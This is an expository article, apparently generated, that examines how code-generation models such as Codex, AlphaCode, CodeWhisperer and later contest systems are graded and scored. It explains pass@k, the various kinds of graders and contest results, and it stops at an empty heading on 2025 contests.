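# Can code-generation models replace human programmers on graded tasks?

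## How programming tasks are graded and how code models are scored

Code-generation models are AI systems that write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Researchers usually measure them on graded tasks, which are programming tasks that a fixed procedure scores, such as a set of tests, a contest judge, a course marker or a reviewer. People also do graded work in exams, in competitions and when colleagues review their code, so the same procedure can score a model and a person. The value of the comparison depends on what the grader checks and how many tries the model gets.

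Much of the early evidence concerns three systems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model trained further on public code, a version of which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, presented AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for a contest problem and submits a handful of them. AWS (2022), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced CodeWhisperer, a service that suggests code inside a programmer's editor based on the comments and code already there. According to AWS's *CodeWhisperer User Guide*, the service's features have since moved into its successor, Amazon Q Developer. AWS will support that successor's editor plug-ins until 30 April 2027, after which customers are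 to use Kiro, a newer AWS tool, according to its *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*.

### How a language model writes code

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a function. The software also needs a rule for when to stop. Chen and colleagues cut Codex off wherever it began a new function, class or print statement, because otherwise it kept writing code beyond the requested function.

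Repeated samples differ because the model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw. If one token has a probability of 80% and another 15%, the less likely token still comes up about one time in seven, and everything after it changes because the model computes each later probability from the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Low temperatures concentrate it on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it out. Greedy decoding, at the bottom of the scale, always takes the most likely token. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses greedy decoding to score its models, with a single deterministic program per problem. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one mid-sized Codex model was 0.2 when only one try counted and 0.8 when one success in a hundred tries was enough, because variety helps when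 there are many tries. Published one-try and hundred-try scores may therefore come from the same model at different settings.

A single completion of this kind is like a program that someone writes on paper and hands in without running it. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it reads files, runs commands, edits code and receives the results. If the first version crashes, the model receives the error message as part of its input for the next step. Human programmers work in much the same way. Li and colleagues note that contestants often run, debug and fix a program many times before they submit it. In that respect, it is fairer to compare a person's score with an agent's than with that of a single completion.

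A test of an agent is also harder to interpret because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, it measures the model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools, limits and instructions. Scores also depend on the computer running the test. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

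### One problem, from description to verdict

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released along with Codex, consists of 164 short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, which already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has a function signature (the function's name, its inputs and the type of its output), a description with examples, a reference solution and a set of unit tests. A unit test calls the function on one input and compares the output with the expected one. The model receives the signature and the description but not the tests, which are used to grade its code.

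Problem 12 in the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is to write a function named `longest` that returns the longest string in a list. If several strings tie, the function should return the earliest of them, and if the list is empty, it should return `None`, Python's empty value. Three hidden tests check that the function returns `None` for an empty list, x for the list x, y, z, and zzzz for a list of six strings in which zzzz comes before the equally long kkkk.

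Chen and colleagues print eight attempts at this problem by the largest Codex model, sampled at temperature 0.8, and mark three correct. Comparing the code with the tests shows why the others fail.

| Attempt | What the code does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the longest string, or `None` for an empty list | Pass |
| 2 | Sorts by length and takes the last string | Fail: returns z where the test expects x |
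| 3 | Reads the first string without checking that there is one | Fail: crashes on the empty list |
| 4 | Sorts alphabetically and takes the last string | Fail: returns z where the test expects x |
| 5 | Finds the positions of the longest strings and takes the earliest | Pass |
| 6 | Same method as attempt 1, spread over more lines | Pass |
| 7 | Computes the greatest length before checking for an empty list | Fail: crashes on the empty list |
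| 8 | Checks for a missing list instead of an empty one | Fail: crashes on the empty list |

OpenAI's *human-eval*, the software that runs the tests, records each attempt as passed, failed or timed out, with no partial credit. Attempts 4, 7 and 8 each pass two of the three tests, so a grader that gave a third of the marks for each test would score them equally, even though attempts 7 and 8 need only a small repair and attempt 4 uses the wrong method. Attempt 4 looks for the string that comes last alphabetically, which happens to be the right answer in the six-string test.

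### The pass@k score

Since one model can both pass and fail the same problem, a score has to state how many tries it allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. One could estimate it by generating k solutions and looking for a pass, but the answer then varies a good deal from run to run. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number of solutions, n, for each problem (200 in their case), count the number c that pass, and compute:

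pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is the share of draws with no working program. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, subtracting it from 1 gives the share of draws with at least one success.

If three out of ten solutions pass, then n = 10 and c = 3. A single try has a 70% chance of failing, so pass@1 is 30%. For five tries, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten solutions, and 21 of those choices contain only failures. The chance that all five fail is 21/252, or about 8%, so pass@5 is about 92%.

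Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives results that are too low on average. For example, if 3 of 10 samples succeed, this method puts the chance that five independent tries all fail at 0.7 to the fifth power, which makes pass@5 83%. That would be right if the model's true success rate were 30%, but 30% is only an estimate from ten samples. The formula with the fraction avoids this bias. Any k of the n solutions are themselves k independent tries, so the chance that a given set of k contains only failures is exactly (1−p)^k, where p is the true success rate. Averaging over all such sets leaves that expected value unchanged. The formula requires at least k samples; with fewer, OpenAI's software reports no figure.

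A benchmark's score is the average of these figures over all its problems, so it doesn't show how the successes are distributed. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 30%. One that solves three problems in ten every time and the rest never has a pass@5 of 30%, while one with a 30% chance on every problem has a pass@5 of 83%. Codex was in between. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single sample from the largest model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, a hundred samples would include a working program about 39% of the time.

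Only a user who can tell which of the five programs is right gets the 92% success rate, since picking one at random gives 30%. Chen and colleagues likewise interpret pass@k as the score of the best sample, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance. They defend the measure by arguing that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, which generating many samples roughly imitates. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) reports results for one, three and five tries on the assumption that developers mainly use a model's top five outputs.

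Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k programs is correct, seems reasonable for a tool that offers suggestions to a programmer. It is much less reasonable for a replacement, because recognising the correct program among several is part of the programmer's job, and arguably the harder part. A system can do some of this selection itself, for instance by running its candidates on the examples in the problem description and discarding those that fail. Pass@1 on the program it then submits is the relevant score for judging replacement. Li and colleagues took a middle course, allowing AlphaCode ten submissions per problem to imitate contest penalties for wrong answers, and treated pass@k as an upper bound.

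### What different graders check, and what they can miss

Unit tests check a program's behaviour only on the inputs their writer thought of, so a program that is wrong only on other inputs will pass, which is a false acceptance. A correct program can also fail, which is a false rejection, typically because a test depends on something the task description left out. In an example Anthropic gives from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for the file in one particular place. Unit tests also don't check how the code is written. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) criticises benchmarks that report only pass@k for leaving out both the quality of the code and how close a failed attempt came.

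A contest judge is a server that runs each submission on hidden tests under time and memory limits. One Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues reproduce allows two seconds and 256 megabytes for inputs of up to 200,000 characters in total, so a correct but slow method fails. The judge thus checks efficiency, which HumanEval hardly does, but it does not check whether the code is maintainable. Contestants learn whether they passed, but not necessarily why they failed. Research datasets built from contest problems often lacked the contest's full set of tests, and Li and colleagues found that in earlier datasets 30% or more of the programs that passed were wrong.

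Lecturers, assistants and automatic grading programs mark coursework against a marking scheme and commonly give partial marks. This suits teaching, because a student who half understands something deserves some credit. But it makes grades hard to use as evidence about whether a model can replace a programmer, because a mark of 80% could mean a working program with poor comments or a program that fails on one case in five.

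Project tests come from existing software. A repository contains a software project's files and the history of changes to them, and a pull request is a proposed change, which the project's maintainers either accept ("merge") or send back. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a reported problem from a popular Python repository and then runs the project's test suite on the agent's change. The fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and should pass once the requested behaviour is there. Other tests passed before and must still pass, so the agent gets no credit for a repair that breaks something else. This is much closer to paid work than writing a single function. Still, the tests cover only what somebody wrote tests for, and they do not check whether a change duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions.

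A human reviewer can notice all of that. Anthropic's guide calls human graders the gold standard for quality, but also expensive and slow. Nogueira and colleagues add that human judgements are subjective, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) suggests that the time and effort they take may be why researchers rarely report evaluations with human participants. Reviewers also miss mistakes that a test would catch. In attempt 8 above, the code checks for a missing list when it should check for an empty one, which is easy to overlook when reading the code but shows up as soon as it runs. Some evaluations now use another language model as the reviewer, with a written list of criteria. This is cheaper than using a person, but the verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises checking them against human ones.

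### Four questions inside "reliable enough to replace"

No single grader can show whether a model could replace a human programmer on a task. It helps to ask separately whether the code passes, whether it is correct, whether a person would accept it, and whether the model achieves this every time. The small `longest` problem is enough to show how these questions differ.

Benchmarks directly measure whether code passes their tests, and attempts 1, 5 and 6 pass. But code can pass without being correct. Consider a program that returns the first string of four or more characters, or the first string in the list if there is none that long, or `None` if the list is empty. It would pass all three hidden tests, but for the list a, bb, ccc it would return a, when the description gives ccc as the answer to that example. `longest` has fewer tests than the HumanEval average of 7.7 per problem, but any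 finite set of tests leaves room for incorrect programs to pass.

A human reviewer may still reject code that works. Attempt 5 passes and is correct, but it ends by checking whether there is exactly one longest string and then does the same thing either way. A reviewer would probably ask for those lines to be removed. They hardly matter in an exercise, but in a repository that other people have to maintain for years, they may be a reason to send the work back.

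A model that passes in three of eight attempts can solve the problem, but an employer who took its first answer would more often than not receive a broken function. Pass^k measures this consistency as the chance that all of k independent attempts pass. At a 30% success rate per attempt, pass^5 is about 0.2%, while pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes, is 83%. People are inconsistent too, so models should be compared with the failure rate of a competent programmer on the same task, with the same grader and the same opportunity to run the code before submitting it.

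## How Codex, AlphaCode and CodeWhisperer worked and what they scored

### Codex

Chen and colleagues made Codex by further training GPT, OpenAI's family of general language models, on code. In May 2020 they collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and discarded those that looked machine-generated, which left 159 gigabytes. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Like GPT, Codex was trained to predict the next token. This taught it to write functions from descriptions because programmers usually put a function's description just before its code.

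With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems. GPT-3, which had no extra training on code, solved none, and GPT-J, an openly available model whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%. With a hundred samples per problem, Codex produced at least one passing program for 70.2% of the problems according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3% according to its detailed results. Chen and colleagues compare some of the problems to simple job interview questions.

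Much of the Python on GitHub consists of scripts, configuration files and stored data, which have little to do with writing a function to a specification. Chen and colleagues therefore trained Codex further on correct standalone functions to produce Codex-S. About 10,000 of the training problems came from contest and interview-practice sites. Another 40,000 or so came from open-source projects, where the researchers recorded each function's inputs and outputs while the project's own tests ran. They had Codex write 100 solutions to each problem and dropped the problem if none passed, reasoning that it was probably ambiguous or too hard. Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 77.5% with 100. Because the new training data resembled the test much more closely than the original GitHub code did, it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to other kinds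 of programming.

The 77.5% figure also depends on using the hidden tests to pick a working program. Of the methods Chen and colleagues tried for choosing without the tests, the best was to take the program whose tokens were most probable under the model, measured by average log-probability. With Codex-S, that program passed on 44.5% of the problems. This is about 7 percentage points better than taking a single sample, but 33 points below the result of using the tests to choose from the same hundred programs.

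### What happened when descriptions got longer

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on longer instructions. They wrote 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character, and combined them into descriptions of increasing length. A two-step description using both of these would turn "Hello World" into "helowold". The share of correct programs fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added step, even though the longer descriptions introduced no new ideas. At that rate, four more steps would reduce the success rate to between a sixteenth and an eighty-first of what it was.

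We would expect this kind of decline if each extra step gave the model another chance to go wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that human programmers are different, because someone who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number. They didn't test people, who do make slips with long lists of instructions. But a person can run the program after each step to see which one went wrong, while Codex wrote its answer in a single pass and couldn't check it this way.

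Codex also made mistakes in matching operations to variables. In one example from the paper, Codex was given a description of a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex's function adds 3 to y and subtracts 4 from x, but it leaves w unchanged and returns only z times w. For x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the answer should be 16, but the function returns 12. It runs without an error, so a user who did not check the result could easily miss the mistake.

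Another weakness is more relevant to work on existing software. When the prompt contained subtly buggy code, Codex wrote worse code than it otherwise could, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The effect grew with model size. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards continuations that resemble the training data, whether or not they are what the user wants.

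Codex did badly on harder problems. APPS, a collection of 10,000 problems from coding websites, has introductory, interview and competition levels. When Codex generated one program per problem, it solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition ones. Chen and colleagues then generated a thousand programs per problem and kept those that gave the right output on three examples from the problem description. When they picked one of the remaining programs for each problem, Codex solved 22.8% of the introductory problems and 3.0% of the competition ones. The model was the same, so the whole improvement came from generating more programs and discarding those that failed the examples. AlphaCode used the same idea on a far larger scale.

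### How AlphaCode got from a million programs to ten

A contest problem specifies what a program must achieve, and the contestant has to find a method. In one example from Li and colleagues, the program receives two strings, s and t. Someone types s one character at a time but may press Backspace instead of any of the characters, which deletes the last character still on the screen. The program has to decide whether this can produce t. The problem statement gives four examples: "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb", "aaa" cannot become "aaaa", and "aababa" can become "ababa". AlphaCode's solution works backwards, which nothing in the statement suggests, comparing the two strings from the end and skipping two letters of s whenever the letters differ.

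The first stage was pre-training on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code in twelve programming languages. This gave the models a general ability to write code before they saw any contest problems. The largest AlphaCode model had 41 billion parameters. In tests with a smaller one, of about a billion, skipping pre-training cut the share of problems solved from 21.5% to 10.5%.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower set of data) using CodeContests, a dataset they built. It has 13,328 training problems with an average of more than 900 human submissions each. Many submissions were wrong, but the researchers kept them and labeled each submission as correct or incorrect. When AlphaCode had to solve a new problem, they always put the "correct" label in the prompt. They also changed the training objective. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability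 to every solution in the data, but a contestant needs only one that works. Li and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that already had a high probability under the model, so that it concentrated on the kinds of solution it could write well.

All the training data was online by 14 July 2021, and all the evaluation problems appeared later. To see whether this mattered, Li and colleagues took one solution from each training problem and submitted it to the evaluation problems. These recycled programs solved 4.1% of the evaluation problems when the team split the problems at random, but none when it split them by date. AlphaCode therefore can't have solved the later problems by submitting old solutions unchanged. The team also looked closely at 50 of AlphaCode's programs and found no copying of the central logic.

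For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the researchers put a random difficulty rating and random topic labels in each prompt. The labels affected the method the programs used. On a problem about prime numbers, 29 of the 2,048 samples labelled "number theory" were correct, compared with 9 of the 2,048 labelled "brute force".

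The system then ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those with the wrong output, which removed about 99% of them. No program passed for roughly one problem in ten. Many other problems had thousands of passing programs, many of which were still wrong. In the Backspace problem, for instance, a program that answered yes or no at random would get all four examples right one time in sixteen.

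To choose among the remaining programs, Li and colleagues trained a second model to generate new test inputs from the problem statement. The system ran up to 8,192 programs on 50 of these inputs and put those with identical outputs into the same cluster, which it could do without knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Li and colleagues suggest that programs in large clusters are more likely to be correct because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to give the same outputs. With a million samples per problem, clustering raised the 41-billion-parameter model's score on the validation problems from 31.8% to 34.2%.

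### AlphaCode's ranking in simulated contests

Li and colleagues also compared AlphaCode with people, using all ten contests with more than 5,000 participants that the contest website Codeforces held between 1 and 28 December 2021. After each contest ended, they submitted AlphaCode's programs to the site's judge and worked out where the system would have placed.

Contest scores depend on speed and wrong attempts as well as on the problems solved, so the researchers had to simulate a timetable. They assumed that 7,500 of Google's specialised AI chips would generate programs throughout the contest, with submissions at three points. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, which puts it slightly below the middle. The figure varied from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. Under other timetables, the average could range from 48.4% with the smallest possible time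 penalties to 77.2% with the largest.

Li and colleagues estimate that these results correspond to a Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than that of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Within the contests, AlphaCode placed just below the middle. They attribute the difference to strong contestants entering more often than weak ones, which makes the field in a typical contest stronger than the pool of recent users. Those users are also a self-selected group of people who like programming contests.

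There are two reasons to discount the result slightly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) points out that the evaluation figures came only from DeepMind. And for problems with several valid answers, Li and colleagues replaced the example output with the one that most human solutions produced, which made filtering easier and affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved. But Codeforces decided whether each program was correct, and the programs are public. It seems clear that AlphaCode could solve new contest problems, and the uncertainty is mostly about its exact ranking.

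AlphaCode's results were not dependable. Li and colleagues ran the evaluation three times, using the same pool of programs in a different order and with new inputs for clustering. In the first run, AlphaCode failed to solve a problem rated 800, the lowest difficulty on the scale, with ten submissions. It solved that problem after 345 wrong submissions in the second run, where the researchers let it continue past ten, and after seven in the third. Yet it solved a much harder problem, rated 1700, in all three runs with at most one wrong submission each time, a combination that would be very unusual for a human contestant.

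### Why the method needed examples and many attempts

Correct programs were rare among AlphaCode's samples. Suppose one program in 10,000 is correct. Ten submissions chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of including a correct one. If filtering with the examples eliminates 99% of the programs but none of the correct ones, one survivor in a hundred is correct, and ten random submissions succeed almost 10% of the time. Li and colleagues found that without filtering, generating more programs did not change the share of problems solved. The proportion of correct programs stays the same however many are generated.

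With filtering and clustering, the largest model solved 16.4% of the test problems using a thousand samples per problem, 25.4% using ten thousand and 29.6% using a hundred thousand. Each improvement required about ten times as much computation.

The method also relies on features of contests that most programming work lacks. A contest statement includes worked examples with exact outputs, and a wrong submission leads only to a penalty. Someone who asks a colleague for a new feature rarely offers either. A person could write the examples specially, but would then be doing part of the work, since deciding exactly what the program should output is often the hard part.

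Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this last point. They replaced the story in one problem with a one-sentence instruction to combine all the numbers in a list using a standard operation called bitwise AND. The share of correct programs from a smaller AlphaCode model rose from 12% to 55%. Much of the difficulty had been in working out what to compute, which the new wording stated directly.

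### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode that kept the overall design but was built on Gemini Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models. It still generated up to a million programs per problem, removed those that failed the problem's examples and grouped the rest by behaviour. The main addition was a second Gemini model, which estimated how likely each program was to be correct and selected the best one from each of the ten largest groups.

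AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from twelve Codeforces contests within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimates that it did better than 85% of participants, and the original better than 46%. Efficiency improved much more. AlphaCode 2 needed about a hundred samples per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million, so most of the progress seems to have come from a better model. Google DeepMind still called the system "too costly to operate at scale", and it still depended heavily on being able to filter out bad programs.

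### CodeWhisperer

CodeWhisperer was a commercial product from the start, built to help people as they wrote code. In AWS's launch post, *Now in Preview*, Jeff Barr begins typing a comment about checking whether a number is prime, and CodeWhisperer offers to finish it. On the next line he chooses between two suggested function definitions, and the tool then suggests the body of the function. Its suggestions also draw on other files in the same project. Amazon trained it on billions of lines of code from open-source projects and its own internal repositories, and on documentation and forums.

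The CodeWhisperer preview, which began on 23 June 2022, supported Python, Java and JavaScript. It included a security scan that looked for vulnerabilities in Python and Java projects, and a reference tracker that flagged suggestions that might resemble a particular piece of training data. Developers could then look at the original and decide whether to use the code, which matters commercially because open-source licences often attach conditions to reuse, such as crediting the author. Neither feature checked whether the code did what the developer wanted.

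AWS advertised on its product page, *Amazon CodeWhisperer*, that developers using the tool were 57% faster and 27% more likely to succeed, based on a test that Amazon ran itself. Even if accurate, these figures measure people working with CodeWhisperer. They give little evidence of what it could do alone, since a developer who rejects a bad suggestion and writes the code by hand still counts as a success.

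### An outside comparison on HumanEval

Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, tested CodeWhisperer on all 164 HumanEval problems in January 2023. They gave the same problems to GitHub Copilot, which ran on a Codex model, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot. Each tool produced one solution per problem. The researchers also repeated the test without the problem descriptions, so the tools saw only the function's name and parameters.

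| Tool | Passed all tests | Passed some tests | Passed no tests | Passed all tests without the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 65.2% | 22.6% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.3% | 23.2% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| CodeWhisperer | 31.1% | 40.2% | 28.7% | 14.6% |

ChatGPT did best even though it was the only one of the three that was not specifically a programming tool. Without the descriptions, its lead over Copilot almost disappeared, which suggests that its advantage came largely from making better use of them. All three tools still solved some problems from the function name alone, presumably because the name of a common function can indicate much of what it does. HumanEval had also been public since 2021, so some of its problems may have been in the tools' training data.

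CodeWhisperer had the largest share of partly working programs. Yetiştiren and colleagues argue that such programs should count as partial successes, because programmers rarely get their own code right the first time. This is reasonable for an assistant, but it assumes that somebody will fix the code, which may be harder than it looks. One task was to compute a text's MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. CodeWhisperer's function used Python's hashing library without importing it, so it crashed. Adding the missing import takes a few seconds, but the function would then crash again, because it passes ordinary text to an operation that accepts only raw bytes.

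The tools were changing quickly. An earlier version of Copilot solved 28.7% of the problems, almost the same as the original Codex model, and the January 2023 version solved 46.3%. CodeWhisperer rose from 24.4% to 31.1% in about two months, though with one attempt per problem, some of that smaller increase could be luck. The newer Copilot solved more problems completely, but it also failed every test on more of them, 30.5% compared with 20.1% for the earlier version.

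### What became of the three systems

OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models from general use in 2023 and reused the name for a coding agent in 2025. The agent is still current. Daniel Vaughan's *The Amazon Q Developer Sunset* (2026) describes a partnership to offer Codex through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. A recent result for "Codex" therefore almost certainly refers to the agent, and the original model's 28.8% on HumanEval does not apply to it.

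AlphaCode did not become a product in the same way. DeepMind (2022) announced in December that the AlphaCode paper had made the cover of *Science*, but *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) notes that outsiders could not use the system at the time. A year later, Google DeepMind said it was working to bring AlphaCode 2's abilities into its Gemini models. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the specialised approach had lost ground to general-purpose reasoning models in contests.

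CodeWhisperer became part of Amazon Q Developer on 30 April 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer rename*. AWS closed Q Developer to new subscriptions on 15 May 2026. Its replacement, Kiro, is an agent-based tool that works from written specifications. Q Developer will continue inside AWS's web console and chat integrations.

### Could any of them have replaced a programmer?

On the evidence of the time, code-generation models could not replace human programmers on graded tasks. Codex's first answer would have failed on about 117 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and CodeWhisperer's on about 113. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student to do better than Codex after one introductory course, though they did not test any students.

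AlphaCode came closer, and it was the only one of these systems to be compared directly with people. It scored roughly as well as a middling contestant on problems it had not seen before. That was a substantial achievement, since earlier models had solved almost no problems at this level. But AlphaCode used thousands of chips in the comparison, and an employer would find its erratic record on easy problems hard to accept.

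None of these evaluations covered most of what programmers do. Chen and colleagues note that programmers also confer with coworkers, write design specifications and upgrade existing software, and they expected Codex to have a limited economic effect partly for this reason. HumanEval and Codeforces also remove much of the uncertainty from programming, because somebody has already decided what the program should do and how to check it.

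The systems' developers expected a person to stay involved. Chen and colleagues wrote that safe use of Codex required human oversight, and AWS told CodeWhisperer's users to review every suggestion before accepting it. A programmer's judgement improved results even in contests, where AlphaCode 2 was strongest. When Google DeepMind let a person specify extra rules for filtering the programs, the system's estimated standing rose from the 85th percentile to above the 90th.

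## Results in programming contests

AlphaCode finished slightly below the middle of the field in its simulated contests of 2021. In July and August 2026, AI systems outscored every human contestant at two of the world's most selective programming competitions. The case for replacing human programmers is stronger in contests than in any other kind of graded task, but contest problems also suit AI systems unusually well.

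### How contests judge a program

A contest problem statement fully specifies the task, including the input format, the maximum input size and the time limit. The contestant submits one short program, which the judge runs on hidden tests.

The time limit often determines which method will pass. Suppose the task is to find the two closest numbers in a list of 200,000. Comparing every pair gives the right answer but takes about 20 billion comparisons, far too many for a two-second limit. Sorting the list first puts the closest numbers next to each other, so the whole job takes a few million steps and finishes in time.

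Some competitions, such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), give partial credit. IOI contestants are school students who work alone on six problems over two days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). One subtask of the problem above might allow at most 1,000 numbers, so the slow method would earn the points for that subtask. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and about one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

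At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts as solved only if the team's program passes every hidden test. Penalty time breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems. For each solved problem, it includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the correct submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission on that problem. On the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), the winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems at times that add up to 1,278 minutes. Its ten wrong submissions added 200 minutes, for a total penalty of 1,478.

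AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds yearly World Tour Finals with two divisions. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers. The heuristic division sets a single optimisation problem that is too hard to solve perfectly, and the best score wins. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives an example from an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest, in which contestants choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route that serves them.

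### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

AlphaCode learned mostly by imitating programs people had written. Later systems added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own programs and training makes the successful ones more likely. They also used far more test-time compute, the computation used while solving a problem, for example to reason longer or make more attempts.

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Ficek and colleagues, who built their systems on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, describe the procedure. At each training step, the model writes 16 programs for each of 64 problems. Software compiles and runs each program, then gives it a reward of 1 if it earns full credit and 0 otherwise. Each reward is compared with the average for the other 15 programs written for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 pass, a passing program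 is 0.8 above the average of the others, 3 of which passed, and a failing program is about 0.27 below. After some rescaling, training raises the probability of the tokens in passing programs and lowers the probability of those in failing ones.

If all 16 programs pass, or none do, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. It therefore learns mainly from problems it solves only some of the time. The feedback is also very coarse, because a single attempt can run to 255,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that precedes the program, and the only signal is whether the final program passed.

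It is hard to say how much of the progress since AlphaCode came from reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think achieves gold* (2025) lists it among the improvements behind a Google result at ICPC, and Ficek and colleagues note that OpenAI's entry for IOI 2024 combined it with a hand-built procedure for choosing submissions. Reinforcement learning added little to their own smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million worked solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised its IOI 2025 score with one program per problem from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%. Without the worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised the original model's score only to 24.9%.

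These figures may understate the importance of reinforcement learning. Ficek and colleagues did not use it to train the larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, on contest code, but they started from a version that NVIDIA had already trained with rewards for verifiable answers. Imitating a stronger model also doesn't explain how that model became strong.

### How GenCorrect generates, tests and refines programs

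AlphaCode chose its ten submissions from a fixed pool of programs. GenCorrect, the procedure that Ficek and colleagues developed, uses the judge's response to each batch of submissions when it writes the next one. For an IOI problem, it works in five rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and the software discards those that don't compile or look incomplete.
2. The software picks ten programs that differ from one another.
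3. It submits these ten and receives a score for each subtask.
4. It puts the scores and a few of the earlier programs into the prompt for the next round.

The second step measures how similar two programs are by comparing short sequences of code. Starting with one program, the software repeatedly adds the candidate that is least similar to its closest match among those already chosen, until it has ten. For example, it would pick a candidate that is 50% and 60% similar to two chosen programs before one that is 90% and 20% similar, because the first candidate's closest match is only 60% similar. The software then groups the remaining programs around these ten and submits one from each group, preferring programs that look complete. It doesn't run them on any tests at this stage, so it relies almost entirely on the judge to tell good programs from bad ones.

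After each round, the software records the best score so far on each subtask. If a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and one program earns only the 20 and another only the 30, the record is 20, 30 and 0. The next prompt contains this record and the earlier programs, and instructs the model to choose one subtask that still has points left to earn. The model may reuse ideas from the earlier programs or start again.

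Ficek and colleagues tested the procedure on the IOI 2025 problems, which they had excluded from the training data. The gold medal threshold was 438.3 out of 600 points.

| Method | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program per problem | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, after one round (10 submissions) | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, after five rounds (50 submissions) | 468 | 502 |
| Best results from 200 programs, all scored by the judge | 461 | 505 |

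The result in the last row requires 200 submissions per problem, which would break the contest's rules. GenCorrect did about as well with 50. The smaller model was ahead after the first round but finished 34 points behind the larger one, which suggests that the larger model made better use of the feedback.

On ICPC problems, the judge returns only a pass or a fail, and the procedure helped much less than on IOI problems. The larger model solved an average of 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail gives the model too little information. Most users of a coding model don't have a judge that awards points for each part of a task, so the IOI gains are probably a poor guide to how much repeated attempts would help them.

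GenCorrect still needs far fewer programs than some of its predecessors. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an earlier system that wrote up to 2,000 programs for each subtask of a problem, in as many as 50 rounds of 40. GenCorrect normally needs at most 1,000 for the whole problem.

### Contests in 2025

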